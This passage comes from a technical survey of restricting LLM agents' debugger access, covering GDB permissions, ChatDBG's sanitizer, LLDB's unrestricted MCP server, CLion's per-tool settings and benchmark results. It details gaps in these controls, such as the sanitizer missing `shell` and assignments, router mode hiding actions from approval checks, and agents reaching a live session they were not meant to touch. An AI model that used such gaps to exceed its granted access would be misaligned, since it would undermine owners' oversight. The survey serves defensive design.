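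This conflict arises because GDB makes its checks in the target layer, where inserting a breakpoint is just another write. kdb checks commands instead, so an administrator can allow `bp`, which sets a breakpoint, and refuse `mm`, which changes memory. This distinction is useful for an agent because permission to insert a fixed trap instruction is much weaker than permission to write any value. Inserting the trap still changes the running code, though, and Thompson and Brennan included kdb's breakpoint commands among those that a lockdown on writing removes.

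Hardware breakpoints leave the code unchanged because the processor watches for the chosen address. Processors have room for only a few, and watchpoints can compete for the same space, so one user's watchpoint may leave no room for another user's breakpoint. According to GDB's *Breakpoint Handling*, GDB starts trying to set software breakpoints when the hardware ones run out. If the owner has turned off memory writes, the agent's ability to set another breakpoint could therefore depend on how many the session already has.

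### Withdrawing a permission from a live session

Revoking a permission is harder than withholding it from the start, because debugger commands leave effects in the target and the session that remain afterward. In Redell's pattern, a program reaches an object through a forwarder, and cutting the forwarder ends that access but does not undo such effects.

The patch that made the Linux kernel's debuggers respect lockdown has this problem. Under lockdown, the kernel stops answering GDB. Lockdown usually begins early in startup, before anyone has connected a debugger. But Thompson and Brennan warn that "bad things" will happen if kgdb has already set breakpoints by then. In a code comment, they add that applying lockdown during an active GDB session could also cause trouble, and their only advice is "don't do that".

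They don't describe the trouble, but the way breakpoints work suggests a cause. The trap instructions are still in the kernel's code. Embecosm, a company that makes tools for embedded software, explains that in GDB's remote debugging protocol, the program on the target's side keeps the instructions that the traps replaced. Here that program is the part of the kernel that lockdown has stopped from responding. GDB can no longer use it to restore the original instructions, so the kernel may keep running into the traps.

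The owner of the example server could run into a milder version of this problem. With the setting `breakpoint always-inserted`, GDB leaves its breakpoint instructions in the code even while the target is stopped. If the owner then turned off `may-write-memory`, GDB presumably couldn't remove them, because restoring the original instructions also requires writing to memory.

An agent's earlier commands can still have effects after a permission is withdrawn, even if the agent wrote nothing to memory. Suppose the harness lets an agent set conditional breakpoints and later starts refusing `print`. GDB still evaluates the existing conditions, or may have sent them to the target to evaluate if the target supports it. If a breakpoint refers to a library that the target hasn't loaded, GDB doesn't check whether the condition is valid until the library loads, which can be long after the agent set it.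 To withdraw the permission fully, the owner would also have to delete the agent's breakpoints and definitions, or end the session.

GDB's permission settings, which Shebs introduced as "user-settable variables", are part of the state they protect. A harness that blocks the agent from using `set` also has to control commands that the session stores for later, such as those in hooks and breakpoint command lists.

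The owner should also turn on observer mode before attaching to the server. Observer mode turns on non-stop mode, and according to GDB's manual, GDB reads that setting only when it starts or connects to a target. Turning observer mode off leaves GDB in non-stop mode, where `continue` resumes only the current thread. An agent that got its full permissions back could then issue `continue` and leave the server's other threads stopped.

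### InspectWare tracks the session for the agent

Shared state causes trouble for agents even when security isn't a concern. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model use pdb to repair faulty model-written Python programs. In early experiments, the model often corrupted the session and got stuck in a loop of errors. For instance, it tried to set breakpoints in post-mortem mode, after the program had failed. The paper contrasts debuggers with stateless tools such as `grep`, because each debugger command depends on the current session and changes it.

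InspectWare is a program that sits between the model and pdb. It divides a session into five modes (start, runtime state, runtime error, post-mortem and done), tracks the current one, and blocks commands that are invalid in that mode. It shows the model the call stack, the line where the program has paused and the active breakpoints. It also removes each breakpoint once the program has reached it, so the model has fewer old ones to track. The model can take four actions: set a breakpoint, continue or restart the program, run Python code inside the paused program, and propose a repair.

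Wang and colleagues tested the system mainly with Qwen2.5-Max, on 607 faulty solutions to practical programming tasks and 151 to competition problems. The best competing method, which logs variable values as the program runs, repaired 64.58% of the solutions to practical tasks and 7.95% of those to competition problems.

| Version of InspectCoder | Practical tasks repaired | Competition problems repaired |
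|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.87% | 12.58% |
| Without changes to the running program | 63.92% | 11.25% |
| No debugger: the model imagines its output | 58.86% | 7.95% |
| pdb without InspectWare | 25.70% | 4.10% |

On these figures, direct access to pdb was worse than having no debugger. In the paper's discussion, the benefit of InspectWare is only 5.44 and 2.65 percentage points, which doesn't match the paper's tables, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Session tracking also doesn't account for all of the benefit, because InspectWare filters and rewrites pdb's long output, which had confused the model.

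InspectWare blocks commands for reliability, when pdb can't sensibly carry them out in the current mode, not to limit the agent's power. Its action for running Python code, which makes up about half of the agent's actions, accepts any code, including code that opens files or starts other programs. A security filter would still need to track the debugger's state in a similar way. For example, a rule that allowed `info locals` in the frame of `handle` but refused it in the frame of `main` would work only if the filter knew which frame GDB had selected.

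Wang and colleagues describe a session in which a program failed because a variable held a list of values nested one level too deep. The agent replaced the value with a flattened version and issued `continue`, and the program finished normally. This confirmed the agent's diagnosis but left the faulty source code unchanged. If the next user of the session saw only the `continue` and its result, they could conclude that the program had no bug.

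### When a programmer and an agent share a session

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) mentions agents that take control of GDB or pdb to investigate a programmer's question. ChatDBG does this in the programmer's open session, so the agent can start from the crash on the screen. But the agent and the programmer then share everything listed in the first table, and either can change it without the other noticing.

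Suppose the programmer sets a breakpoint on `find_user` and asks for help, and the agent sets another on `handle`. The programmer then types `commands`, without a number, to attach commands to the `find_user` breakpoint. According to an older copy of GDB's manual, `commands` without a number refers to the last breakpoint set, so the programmer's commands would be attached to the agent's breakpoint instead. GDB avoids a related problem in non-stop mode by not selecting a thread just because it has stopped. Otherwise, the selection could change just as the user entered a command meant for the previous thread. An agent that issues `up` while the programmer is typing causes the same problem by changing the selected frame.

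Secrets can also pass from the programmer to the agent. According to GDB's *Value history*, the debugger saves each value that `print` displays in a numbered history, and later expressions can refer to it. If the programmer printed the access key an hour ago, it is probably still in the history. An owner who kept the agent out of the frame of `main` would also have to consider which values the programmer had already printed.

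The programmer may also run the agent's commands without meaning to. If the harness checks only what the agent types, the programmer's `continue` goes unchecked, even though it triggers any conditions and command lists the agent left on breakpoints. An agent without permission to resume the server can therefore still decide part of what happens when the programmer resumes it.

Separate sessions would avoid these problems, but Linux lets only one debugger control a given thread. The agent therefore needs a different target to have its own session.

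### Core dumps

A core dump is the simplest alternative target, because several debuggers can open the same file at once. With no live process, there are no conflicts over memory, execution or breakpoints. The agent also has its own selected frame, debugger variables, settings and user-defined commands, rather than sharing them with the programmer. It can still confuse itself by changing this state, and it can still read the key.

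An agent that has only a core dump loses the history of the crash. *DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, where that history was essential. The interpreter crashed when it called a method through an outdated cache entry. Another function had removed the method much earlier without clearing the cache, and that function was no longer on the call stack at the time of the crash. A core dump would contain the outdated entry but might offer little evidence of how it got there.

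### Recorded executions

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a recording system that works with ordinary programs, compilers and operating systems. It logs the results of system calls and the order in which threads ran, and uses the log to repeat the same execution later. *Implementation of Live Reverse Debugging in LLDB* (Savidis and Tsiatsianas, 2021) compares debugging from a recording to playing a film forward and backward without being able to change the plot.

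An agent can still step through a recording and stop at breakpoints. *OmniLink* (2026), which presents a tool for checking concurrent programs, used rr to return to a particular operation and examine data missing from the original logs. On the example server, `continue` would no longer affect any users, because the replay takes the storage service's answers from the recording. A careless step wouldn't matter much either, because the agent can go back. In plain GDB, as Sun and colleagues point out, such a step can change the target irreversibly and force the agent to start again.

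Their agent had rr and pwndbg, a GDB extension for examining memory. Using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it repaired 179 of 200 real security flaws in C and C++ programs, compared with 164 without those two tools. The repair rate fell most, from 86.7% to 70.6%, for flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Repairing such flaws often requires tracing a bad value back to its origin, which rr is good at, but the researchers removed both tools together, so the result doesn't isolate rr's contribution.

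With a recording, the agent can't run experiments that would send the program down a different path, such as correcting `u` to see whether the server then continues. In InspectCoder's tests, removing the ability to change the running program lowered the repair rate on practical tasks by about four percentage points, which suggests the loss is modest, at least for short Python programs. Savidis and Tsiatsianas built a debugger that lets a user step backward in a live program and then try another path. That restores the experiments but also most of the danger, because no debugger can undo what the program has sent over a network.

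rr also can't record every failure well. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) notes that its logs are large and that it runs threads one at a time, which slows parallel programs considerably. It also doesn't reproduce weak memory effects, as the work on *OmniLink* found. These occur when one processor core sees another's writes in an unexpected order, and they cause some of the most obscure bugs in concurrent programs. And somebody has to be recording when the failure happens.

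A recording puts secrets at greater risk than a core dump does. Savidis and Tsiatsianas warn that a recording may contain passwords and security keys. The example server reads its access key from a file, and rr logs the data that system calls return, so the recording should contain the key even if the server later erases it from memory.

### Disposable copies

If the agent needs to experiment, the owner can give it a copy of the target that nobody else uses. The agent can then write to memory, call functions and leave breakpoints behind without disturbing anyone else's work. The owner can also withdraw the agent's permissions simply by discarding the copy and the debug session together. InspectCoder's agent restarts the program after a failed experiment. The benchmark that Sun and colleagues used puts each faulty program in its own container, which separates it from the rest of the machine.

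This arrangement keeps all of the debugger's commands, but it needs a reproducible failure. DebugHarness starts from an input that reliably causes the crash. If the example server failed only after a week of live traffic, a fresh copy might never fail.

Discarding the copy also undoes only the changes made inside it. If the copy has the real access key and can reach the storage service, `print find_user(cfg, id)` still sends a real request. The owner can avoid this by giving the copy a dummy key and a test version of the service, which also keeps the real key away from the agent. But if the server is crashing because its real key has expired, the copy won't reproduce the crash.

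## Which commands published LLM debugging tools allow

ChatDBG and LLDB's MCP server both run on the programmer's own machine, often in a session the programmer has already opened. There is no disposable environment to limit the damage, so what the agent can do depends on which commands the tool accepts. ChatDBG checks each command before running it, LLDB's server accepts any command, and some newer systems give the model a separate tool for each operation.

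### The commands ChatDBG offers

ChatDBG's prompt for Python programs lists five commands that the model may issue through the `debug` function: `bt`, `up`, `down`, `list`, and `p` with an expression. None of them resumes the program or sets a breakpoint. ChatDBG takes over when a Python program raises an exception, so the agent examines the program's state after the failure, much as it would with a core dump.

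A model probably knows the common libraries but not the programmer's own code, so Levin and colleagues added four commands for finding source code.

| Command | Works in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `info` with a name | pdb | The documentation of a function or class, and its source code if the user wrote it |
| `slice` with a variable | Python notebooks | The earlier code that contributed to the variable's value |
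| `code` with a file and line | LLDB | The source code around that line |
| `definition` with a file, line and name | LLDB | The place where the program defines the name, and the code there |

The `slice` command collects the code that produced a value. That code may be scattered across a notebook, because a notebook divides a program into cells that the user can run in any order.

All four commands return source code or documentation rather than values from the running program, so they wouldn't show the example server's access key unless somebody had written it into the source. They can still be very informative. For example, `definition server.c:16 find_user` would show the function that returned the null pointer, even though that function is no longer on the call stack when the server crashes.

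ChatDBG passes the model's text to the debugger's ordinary command processor, so the list of commands in the prompt doesn't restrict what the model can run. Enforcement depends on a check before the text reaches the processor, which Levin and colleagues call the sanitizer.

### Why the sanitizer treats Python and C differently

For Python, the sanitizer checks that every function called in a command is on a user-configurable list. For C, C++ and other native code, it rejects any command that calls a function.

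Levin and colleagues' reasons are that "code provenance is harder to track" in native code and that the languages are more permissive. A Python function normally records its name and the module that defined it, and `info` uses Python's standard libraries to look up this kind of information. In C, an expression can call a function through a pointer, so its text may not show which function will run. Refusing every call makes it unnecessary to identify the function.

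The stricter rule would also be more inconvenient in Python. In one of the paper's sessions, a student's program should have produced five statistics, one per trial. The model ran `p len(stats)`, got 150, and traced the fault to a function that returned the whole sample instead of one number. In another session, it used `p np.mean(stats)` to check an average. Without `len` and `np.mean`, it would have had to count and average the values itself from printed output that might be abbreviated.

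An agent investigating the example server needs no such calls, because `print u` and `print id` are enough. The sanitizer would refuse `print find_user(cfg, id)`, so the agent couldn't accidentally send a request to the storage service. The rule is more of a burden in C++, where programs often use a function such as `size()` to find the length of a list.

The sanitizer doesn't protect secrets, because an agent can print one without calling a function, as in `print cfg.key`. Levin and colleagues also describe no rule for assignments or for native debugger commands that reach the host, such as `shell`, so the sanitizer may not block them.

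Some information reaches the model without a command that could be checked. When ChatDBG builds its first prompt for a Python program, it describes the program's objects by calling their `__repr__` methods, and these calls can run the target's code. The prompt also includes the program's command-line arguments and standard input, if the debugger can supply them, and the commands the programmer has already typed, with their output. A programmer who printed the access key and then asked ChatDBG about the crash would send the key with the question. ChatDBG shortens long lists and stops after three levels of nested values, but only to keep the prompt manageable.

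The `--unsafe` flag turns off ChatDBG's sanitizer. Levin and colleagues intend it for isolated environments, where a destructive command can't damage the programmer's machine, but isolation doesn't make the data in the target less sensitive.

### How few commands the model used

Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG with `gpt-4-1106-preview`, an OpenAI model from late 2023, so the success rates are dated. The Python tests used 22 faulty student programs of 29 to 181 lines, and the researchers ran each one ten times in every configuration. When the programmer typed only `why?`, ChatDBG explained the bug and gave a usable fix 57% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the same stack trace and question without debugger access. A question about the specific failure raised the rate to 67%, and one follow-up request raised it to 85%.

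With debugger access, the model issued between 0 and 12 commands per run, most often `info`, `slice` and `p`. Of these, `info` and `slice` only find source code. Without `slice`, access to the rest of the debugger rarely improved success on notebooks.

This suggests that a useful command set can be very small, at least for short programs that have already failed. However, the prompt influenced the model's choices, which weakens the evidence. It named the five commands and required one `info` call for nearly every name in the code leading up to the error. With a different prompt, the model might have tried to set breakpoints. Student programs also rarely have bugs that appear only after a week of live traffic.

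The C and C++ tests used eight real programs of 700 to 58,900 lines, again with ten runs each. ChatDBG fixed the root cause in 36% of runs and only the immediate cause in another 55%. One program, like the example server, crashed on a null pointer. In this program, invalid input had corrupted a data structure. ChatDBG correctly identified the pointer but usually suggested ignoring the null value instead of rejecting the input, which was the proper repair.

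The model already had the facts but chose the wrong repair, so more debugger commands might not have helped. In another program, `bc`, the root cause was in code that a tool had generated from a different file, and ChatDBG couldn't properly answer the model's `definition` requests there. The agent needed a better way to read source code, which would add little risk.

Levin and colleagues don't report whether the sanitizer was on during these tests, so the results don't show how many repairs it prevents, or whether its ban on calls prevents more repairs in C++ than its allowlist does in Python.

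### LLDB's MCP server accepts any command

LLDB's MCP server has no equivalent of the sanitizer. The programmer starts it from LLDB's prompt with `protocol-server start MCP` and an address to listen on. LLDB's documentation describes a single tool, `lldb_command`, which takes a debugger's ID number and a command as text, so the agent can issue even `expression`, `register write` and `script`.

The server's developer, Devlieghere (2025), in *[RFC] Adding MCP support to LLDB*, describes first building a separate tool for every command and subcommand, each with its help text as documentation. The client had to send all that text with every request, which took more tokens (the units in which models read text) than were available. Devlieghere then tried tools for top-level commands only, and finally a single tool for everything, which worked just as well in testing.

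The decision not to use separate tools was about cost, but it also affected security. With separate tools, an owner could have withheld `expression` by leaving one tool out. This would have only partly restricted expression evaluation, because LLDB also evaluates expressions inside backticks in the arguments of other commands.

Devlieghere also gives an example in which a model with access to every LLDB command needed only a few, none of them dangerous. Asked to set a breakpoint on every line containing a `return`, Claude read the source with `list`, set the breakpoints with `breakpoint set`, and checked them with `breakpoint list`. This was a little clumsy, since a colleague remarked that LLDB can do it with one pattern-matching command.

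During the code review, Harrison (2025), in *[lldb] Add Model Context Protocol (MCP) support to LLDB*, warned that a running server could execute arbitrary debugger commands and might be able to start arbitrary processes. Harrison asked for a build option to leave the server out, since some distributors of LLDB might want to do so for security reasons. Devlieghere (2025) added one three days later, but it doesn't restrict what an included server will run. LLDB's documentation for the server doesn't repeat Harrison's warning or offer any other security advice. A programmer who follows its setup instructions for Claude Code or Visual Studio Code could easily miss that the agent has gained a way to run programs on the host.

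LLDB's developers have since added tools that the documentation doesn't cover. LLVM's *[lldb] Make MCP server instance global* describes one that lists the debuggers and their targets so that the model can choose between them. In July, Devlieghere (2026), *[lldb] Add MCP tools to create and destroy debugger instances* added `debugger_create` and `debugger_delete`. An agent can now start a new debugger through MCP as well as command the ones already running.

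Agents can also reach more debugging sessions than before. LLDB includes a program, `lldb-mcp`, that connects an agent to its MCP server. According to LLVM's *[lldb-mcp] Multiplex across all discovered LLDB instances*, the program now connects to every LLDB server registered in `~/.lldb` and presents them to the agent as one. If a programmer has one LLDB attached to a test copy of the example server and another attached to the live server, with MCP running in both, an agent that is supposed to work on the test copy can also send commands to the live one.

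The agent selects a session by an address containing LLDB's process number and the debugger's ID. Unlike a capability, this address can be forged, and the agent can get it from the list of sessions anyway. A model could easily choose the wrong session.

MCP standardises how a model sends commands to a debugger and receives the results, but any restriction on those commands has to come from another program. In DebugHarness, Sun and colleagues used MCP to connect their agent to GDB, rr and pwndbg, and they chose GDB partly for its extensive scripting features. They describe MCP as a layer that separates the model's unpredictable reasoning from the tools' predictable execution.

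### Separate tools for separate operations

CLion, JetBrains' C and C++ editor, takes an approach closer to the one Devlieghere abandoned. According to *Agentic debugging*, the November 2026 version offers agents debugger tools over MCP, and the programmer can turn each one on or off. The tools fit the categories of effect fairly well.

| Effect | CLion tools, without their `xdebug_` prefix |
|---|---|
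| Read the target's state | `get_stack`, `get_threads`, `get_frame_values`, `get_value_by_path`, `get_registers`, `read_memory`, `disassemble` |
| Control execution | `start_debugger_session`, `control_session`, `run_to_line`, `set_breakpoint`, `remove_breakpoint` |
| Write to the target | `set_variable` |
| Evaluate an expression | `evaluate_expression` |

CLion's tool names describe their effects better than GDB's command names do. A programmer can turn off `set_variable` and `evaluate_expression` and leave the agent with `get_stack` and `get_frame_values`, which should be enough to find the null pointer in the example server. Turning off only `set_variable` wouldn't prevent writes, because a C expression can contain an assignment. Breakpoint conditions may also allow writes, since they are expressions in most debuggers, and JetBrains doesn't explain whether turning off `evaluate_expression`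 affects them.

The access key is still exposed, because `get_frame_values` shows local variables, and those in the frame of `main` include `cfg`. The settings apply to a tool as a whole, so a programmer can't allow `get_frame_values` for `handle` and refuse it for `main`.

Like LLDB's developers, CLion's found that tool descriptions take up tokens in the model's context even when nobody is debugging. CLion therefore has an optional "router mode", which gives the model one general tool, `execute_tool`, and keeps the descriptions in a separate document that the agent loads when it needs them.

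Router mode makes outside checks harder. Many agent harnesses can require approval for particular tools by name, but in router mode the agent calls `execute_tool` both to read the stack and to change a variable, so a harness would have to inspect the arguments to tell these actions apart. JetBrains doesn't specify whether a tool the programmer has turned off stays unavailable through `execute_tool`, so anyone relying on the individual settings should test that first.

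Independent developers have published other debugger servers, which divide debugger functions into separate tools to varying degrees. Glama's *gdb mcp*, a listing in a directory of MCP servers, describes tools for getting a backtrace, listing the variables in a frame and expanding a structure. The server communicates with GDB or LLDB through the Debug Adapter Protocol, which editors use to send structured requests to debuggers. The server also has a `dbg_evaluate` tool, and the example given for it adds two fields of a structure. Metorial's *mcp server gdb* describes another server with separate tools, where the server's owner can set a time limit for GDB commands.

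A tool that accepts any debugger command can undo the benefit of providing separate tools for specific tasks. Glama's *LLDB MCP Server* lists individual tools for tasks such as showing source code and looking up symbols, but it also lists `lldb_run_command`, which runs arbitrary LLDB commands, so an agent with access to it can use all of LLDB. Glama's *GDB Lite MCP* does not divide GDB's commands into separate tools. Its `gdb_exec` sends any command to GDB, and its `gdb_spawn` can start a program, open a core file, attach to a process or connect to a remote target.

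Another LLDB server that Glama lists has settings named `LLDB_MCP_ALLOW_LAUNCH` and `LLDB_MCP_ALLOW_ATTACH`. Judging by the names, an owner could let an agent start a test copy of the server being debugged without letting it attach to the live one, much as Yama's level 1 does. The owner sets them in the agent's configuration, outside the debug session, so typing `set` in the debugger won't change them. But the listing's example configuration sets both to 1, and a programmer in a hurry will probably copy it.

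Some developers want more specialised tools for reasons unrelated to security. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* argues that `next`, `step` and `print` make an agent take many small steps, and that agents need interfaces that return higher-level summaries of program state. A summary with fixed contents would also be easier for an owner to review than a command that accepts expressions. kdb separates plain `bt` from reading memory at a chosen address for the same reason.

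Restrictions can also depend on what the agent has already done. InspectWare blocks commands that don't apply in the session's current mode. Magnuson and colleagues' pdb agent can't edit files until a debugger command has succeeded.

### TraceGate chooses the evidence

*TraceGate* (Schuler, Mate and colleagues) controls which evidence a model sees after a program fails. The paper criticises tools such as ChatDBG and InspectCoder for letting the model decide what evidence to gather, with no outside control over its scope, cost or relevance. ChatDBG does have an outside control, its sanitizer, but this restricts which code runs rather than which evidence the model gathers.

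When a Python program fails a test, TraceGate captures a snapshot containing the error, the context of the crash and some information about the program's state. Before each repair attempt, it summarises the failure, the snapshot, the remaining budget and the history of attempts as a list of numbers. An evidence policy uses this list to choose an action, such as showing the crashed frame with its local variables, showing the full snapshot or fetching more context with a helper program. The model receives the evidence that this action produces. A separate policy decides whether to increase the budget.

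Both policies are contextual bandits, fairly simple learning algorithms that try different actions and learn which ones bring the most reward in which circumstances. The reward rises when a repair succeeds or makes progress, and falls with tokens used, time taken and repeated failures that yield nothing new.

Schuler and colleagues applied TraceGate to cases that existing repair tools had failed to solve in two attempts. Across three sizes of the model Qwen3.5 and five repair tools, it solved 20.5% of these cases on average. For the strongest repair tool, this raised the overall share of solved cases by 7.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from trying again, because 5.7% of cases went from unsolved to solved when the researchers reran an unchanged setup.

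TraceGate solved an average of 169 of 203 cases over five runs, while a version that always disclosed the full snapshot solved 163 and used 22.3% more tokens. The difference in solved cases is small, and in a separate test with GLM-4.7-Flash, full disclosure recovered slightly more of the remaining cases (21.28% against 20.64%). These results suggest that a model can often manage without the full snapshot, but they don't prove that showing it less improves repairs.

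TraceGate's reward does not penalize exposing secrets. If showing local variables helped repair a program, the policy would learn to show them, even if one contained an access key. TraceGate also does not change what the repair tool can do, so a tool that could run code before still can. The tests covered only Python programs, most of them small.

### How the tools compare

The table covers what each tool's developers document, and for TraceGate only what it adds to a repair tool.

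| Tool | What the model sends | Function calls | Writes to the target | Host commands | Where the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDBG, Python | Command text | Only listed functions | No separate rule | The list covers those that need a function call | In ChatDBG, before pdb runs the command |
| ChatDBG, C and C++ | Command text | Refused | No rule described | No rule described | In ChatDBG, before the debugger runs the command |
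| LLDB's MCP server | Command text | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Nowhere |
| GDB Lite MCP | Command text | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None listed |
| CLion | A tool's name and arguments | Through `evaluate_expression`, if on | Through `set_variable` or `evaluate_expression`, if on | No dedicated debugger tool | In CLion's MCP settings |
| TraceGate | No debugger commands | None | None | None | Before the model receives the evidence |

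None of these tools has a rule that would let the agent see `u` and `id` but not the access key. Their restrictions mostly limit what code the agent can run and what it can change, which protects the target and the host better than it protects secrets.

ChatDBG's sanitizer runs before the debugger interprets a command, so it can only check the command's text. GDB's `may-call-functions` and `may-write-memory` settings could back it up by blocking function calls and memory writes directly, but Levin and colleagues don't mention using them.

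## How agents perform when a debugger replaces the shell

One way to find out which rights an agent needs for its tasks is to remove a tool and count the tasks the agent can no longer do. Researchers have done this with the shell, and several groups have measured how much a debugger helps agents. One group compared pdb's commands with a shorter list, but the shorter list gives an agent about as much authority, so the results are only indirect evidence about restricted command sets.

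### Taking the shell away

Magnuson and colleagues compared two agents that differed mainly in how they could run code. The shell agent could issue any shell command. The pdb agent instead had a persistent pdb session and a restricted tool for running Python setup scripts. Both had the same prompts, budgets and sandbox, and the same tools for navigating and editing the code and running tests.

The agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent must change the code so that certain failing tests pass and other tests don't break. The researchers let the agents read and run the failing tests, which the benchmark normally hides, so the scores aren't comparable with published rankings. They used two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and ran each agent three times on every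 task. A third agent had both the shell and pdb.

| Tools for running code | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| pdb, no shell | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and pdb | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Replacing the shell with pdb lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.1 percentage points with Nemotron and 16.4 with GPT-OSS. These drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation across the three runs was at most 1.4 points for the shell and pdb agents. The pdb agent was also less reliable. With GPT-OSS, it solved 28.6% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 44.8% for the shell agent. It also used about twice as many tokens per solved task with GPT-OSS, while Nemotron's token use was similar with either tool.

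Magnuson and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing shell rather than to pdb, because scores did not fall when pdb was added to the shell (third row). If pdb confused or distracted the models, it should have lowered those scores too.

Another difference between the agents complicates this argument. Only the pdb agent, which had no shell, had to use the debugger before it could edit files. This lock returned whenever the harness summarised the work and started a fresh context, which happened at least once every 50 turns. The researchers added the lock because early versions of the pdb agent edited files without inspecting the program, then alternated between failing tests and more blind edits until the budget ran out. The lock reduced this behaviour, so it probably helped the pdb agent, but the experiment doesn't measure its effect separately.

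Training may explain part of the drop in performance. Nobody outside the companies that built the models knows how much practice each one had with a shell or with pdb. Nemotron's developers list SWE-bench Verified among the sources of its agent training data, so some of its skill with the shell may come from practice on these same tasks.

The performance gap between the debugger and the shell stayed roughly constant as the size of the correct repair grew, although a debugger might be expected to do better on harder bugs. Only 22 of the 500 tasks required changes to three or more files, so there is little evidence about large repairs. In an early run, the shell exposed the benchmark's answers to the agent, and the researchers had to block that access.

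### Whether pdb solved different tasks

An agent that solves fewer tasks overall could still be worth running if it solves some that the other agent can't. A single run of each agent suggested that the pdb agent did, but chance could also explain that result. If both agents have an even chance of solving a task and each tries it once, there is a one in four chance that only the pdb agent succeeds, which would make the task look like one that needs a debugger.

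Magnuson and colleagues therefore asked whether a second attempt is more useful with the same agent or with the other one. Suppose the shell agent solved a task in *s* of its three runs and the pdb agent in *d* of its three. The estimated chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is then:

```
two shell runs:     1 - C(3 - s, 2) / 3
one run of each:    1 - (3 - s)(3 - d) / 9
```

Here `C(m, 2)` is the number of ways to choose two of *m* runs. If the shell agent solved the task twice and the pdb agent solved it once, any two of the shell runs include a success, so the first estimate is 1. The second is 1 − (1 × 2)/9, or about 0.78.

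With Nemotron, two shell runs together solved 62.7% of the tasks on average, while one shell run and one pdb run together solved 60.3%. With GPT-OSS, the figures were 64.7% and 60.0%. When the researchers pooled all three runs, far fewer tasks seemed solvable only by the pdb agent, so most of its apparent specialisation was luck.

In Magnuson and colleagues' pilot study, which ran each agent once, Nemotron's pdb agent scored higher than its shell agent, at 57.0% against 55.6%. They attribute much of this to the same variation between runs. That explains the small lead well, but it explains less well the pdb agent's later fall to 49.6%, a drop about five times the standard deviation across the three main runs. Some change in the setup between the two studies probably contributed. If so, how much performance an agent loses without the shell depends a good deal on the design of the agent that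 replaces it.

### Agents that ignore their debugger

*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents, none of which had a general shell. The first had no debugger but could view files, rewrite code and run the tests. The second could also use all of pdb's commands, and the third gained pdb only after five attempts at a repair. Nine models worked on 133 short exercises, ten handmade bugs of the kind that lead people to use a debugger, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues. Each attempt allowed at most 50 steps and ten rewrites.

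*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, pdb lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models that benefited were trained to reason at length before answering. Even so, the strongest models in debug-gym struggled to make full use of pdb, according to Magnuson and colleagues. *SWE-PDB* (Liu, Hu and Xia, 2026) similarly found that models with access to pdb seldom used its commands for inspecting a running program, but that training substantially improved both their use of the tool and their results. An agent's poor performance with a debugger may therefore reflect a lack of training with it, which an owner can't fix by allowing more commands.

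In *Debug2Fix*, Garg and Huang (2026) added a debugger to a coding agent that kept its shell. In one version, the agent could use the debugger tools directly. In another, it could use the debugger only by asking a subagent, a second agent running on the same model, which operated the debugger and reported back. The last version also blocked file edits until the main agent had consulted the subagent at least once. Magnuson and colleagues adapted this lock. The table shows the share of 186 Java bugs that each version repaired.

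| Setup | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools for the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugger through a subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Subagent, with edits blocked until its first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

Sonnet's score fell from 75.7% to 64.5% when it had a debugger, though Garg and Huang's text gives a somewhat larger drop than their table. When they inspected the runs, they found that the main agent had used a debugger tool on only 17 bugs. It repaired 14 of those, compared with 11 when it had no debugger. If these counts are for Sonnet, as the context suggests, the entire loss came from bugs on which the agent did not use the debugger. The longer list of tools may have distracted it, or the drop may be partly chance, since each version ran only once.

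The gains in the last row are large, but they don't come from the debugger alone. GPT-5 used nearly three times as many tokens in that version as without a debugger, so the extra work may explain some of its improvement. This explanation fits Sonnet less well, because Sonnet gained 9.8 points with only about 13% more tokens. When Garg and Huang left editing unblocked on 400 Python issues, Sonnet consulted the subagent on 8.1% of tasks and gained 0.8 points, while GPT-5 consulted it on 61.4% and gained 5.0.

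The subagent's work is more informative about least privilege than the scores are. It had tools to start a debugging session, control execution, manage breakpoints, inspect the program, and read or search files, but none for editing. In a sample of 50 tasks, about 53% of the main agent's questions asked where an exception came from or why the program behaved as it did, and another 30% asked for the values of variables or attributes. The rest asked which assertion had failed, whether execution reached a certain line, or whether a repair had worked. An agent can answer most of these questions by pausing a program and reading its state. But the inspection tool could also evaluate arbitrary expressions, and Garg and Huang don't report how often the subagent needed to do more than read the program's state.

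Garg and Huang also examined 50 failures. In 18, the debugging session never started properly, usually because of a problem building or launching the tests. In 17, the subagent gave the right answer but the main agent wrote a wrong or incomplete repair. More powerful debugger commands would not have solved either problem.

### Eight commands instead of pdb's

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* offers the best evidence that a shorter list of commands can work better. The researchers replaced pdb's line-by-line commands with eight that work on whole function calls. When the agent selects a call, it sees the arguments, the return value, each statement that ran and the variables it changed. Six commands set or clear breakpoints and move between calls. Of the other two, `call-tree` summarises the calls below the current one, and `execute` runs a statement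 the agent chooses.

The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, and all three agents kept a shell.

| Model | Shell only | With pdb | With the eight commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
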